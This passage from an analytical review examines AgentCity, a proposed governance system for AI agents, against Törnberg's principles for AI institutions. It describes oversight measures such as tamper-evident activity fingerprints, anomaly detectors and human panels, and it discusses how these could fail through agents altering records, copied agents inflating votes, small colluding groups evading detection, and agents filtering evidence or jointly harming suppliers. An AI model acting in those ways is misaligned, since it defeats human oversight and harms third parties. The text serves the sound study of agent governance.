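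Before anyone evaluates the work, the agent must submit a fingerprint of its activity record, which would reveal any later change to the record. A detector compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and can freeze the work until people review it. Serious cases go to a panel of at least five people with no stake in the agents involved.

The most useful part of AgentCity for recursive orchestration is its chain of ownership. Every sub-agent and tool inherits its owner from whatever created it, and that owner bears penalties such as a lost deposit. The panel can directly penalise the registered owner of even a sub-agent ten levels down, whereas in the DeepMind framework a claim for damages has to pass back through each delegate in turn.

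The paper has no test results because the experiments were still running when it appeared. The researchers had completed only small pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. They plan to run 200 agents under four sets of rules, and they predict that agents under the full system will complete more than 80 percent of their project milestones and agents with no governance fewer than 40 percent. A fixed program will stand in for the human panel, so even good results wouldn't show how well people can do that job.

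The separation is also weaker at the top than lower down. The panel that judges cases can amend the basic rules, so the same people can write a rule and apply it. The system's own agents register members, run the debates, present the evidence and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang assume these agents are trustworthy and leave their possible failure to later research. An agent that chooses what evidence the voters see has much the same influence as an orchestrator that chooses which options reach the finance director.

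### Törnberg's principles

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) provides a broader standard for judging such designs. It proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, drawn from research on how communities manage shared resources and how scientists correct one another. Törnberg presents these principles as ideas to test. The paper's main example is a journal for AI research agents that Törnberg runs, so it is not independent evidence that the principles work.

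The table applies them to AgentCity.

| Principle | How AgentCity compares |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit from shared services contribute to them | Members pay deposits and fees, but at the default settings income covers only about half of spending |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Panel members must avoid conflicts of interest, and a large majority can penalise one who misbehaves |
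| Different functions stay separate | Three branches do different work, but the panel both judges and amends the basic rules |
| Judgements come from independent viewpoints | A poll records opinions before the debate, but the agents may share a model |
| Criticism leads to correction | Agents can write new rules for a failed task, up to three times |
| People set the purposes and agents choose the methods | People write the basic rules and agents write the working rules |
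| The institution learns from experience | Agents can revise working rules, and people can revise the rest |

AgentCity does best on human direction. Its planned experiment also uses the design Törnberg recommends, in which similar groups of agents work under different rules so that researchers can see the rules' effect.

The design's weakest point is the independence of its reviewers. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different owners and, where possible, different model families. Ruan and Zhang also favour using several suppliers, and acknowledge that having agents double-check a task may achieve little if they all run on one model. Voting has a related problem because agents are easy to copy and each has one vote, so an owner who can afford more deposits can cast more votes. The design includes a check for groups that vote suspiciously alike, but Ruan and Zhang concede that it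 may miss small groups.

Törnberg also argues that human authority over agents must be accountable to the people the agents affect. Ruan and Zhang instead assume that if each agent serves its owner and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will serve human interests. That doesn't follow when the owners all gain at somebody else's expense. Suppose 50 buyers run their purchasing agents under such a system, and the agents vote to pay every supplier 90 days late. Each agent has served its owner, the software applies the rule correctly, and anyone can read the rule. No member complains to the panel, and the suppliers have no vote. Unless the basic rules already protect the suppliers, they would need a court or a regulator to make the buyers pay on time.
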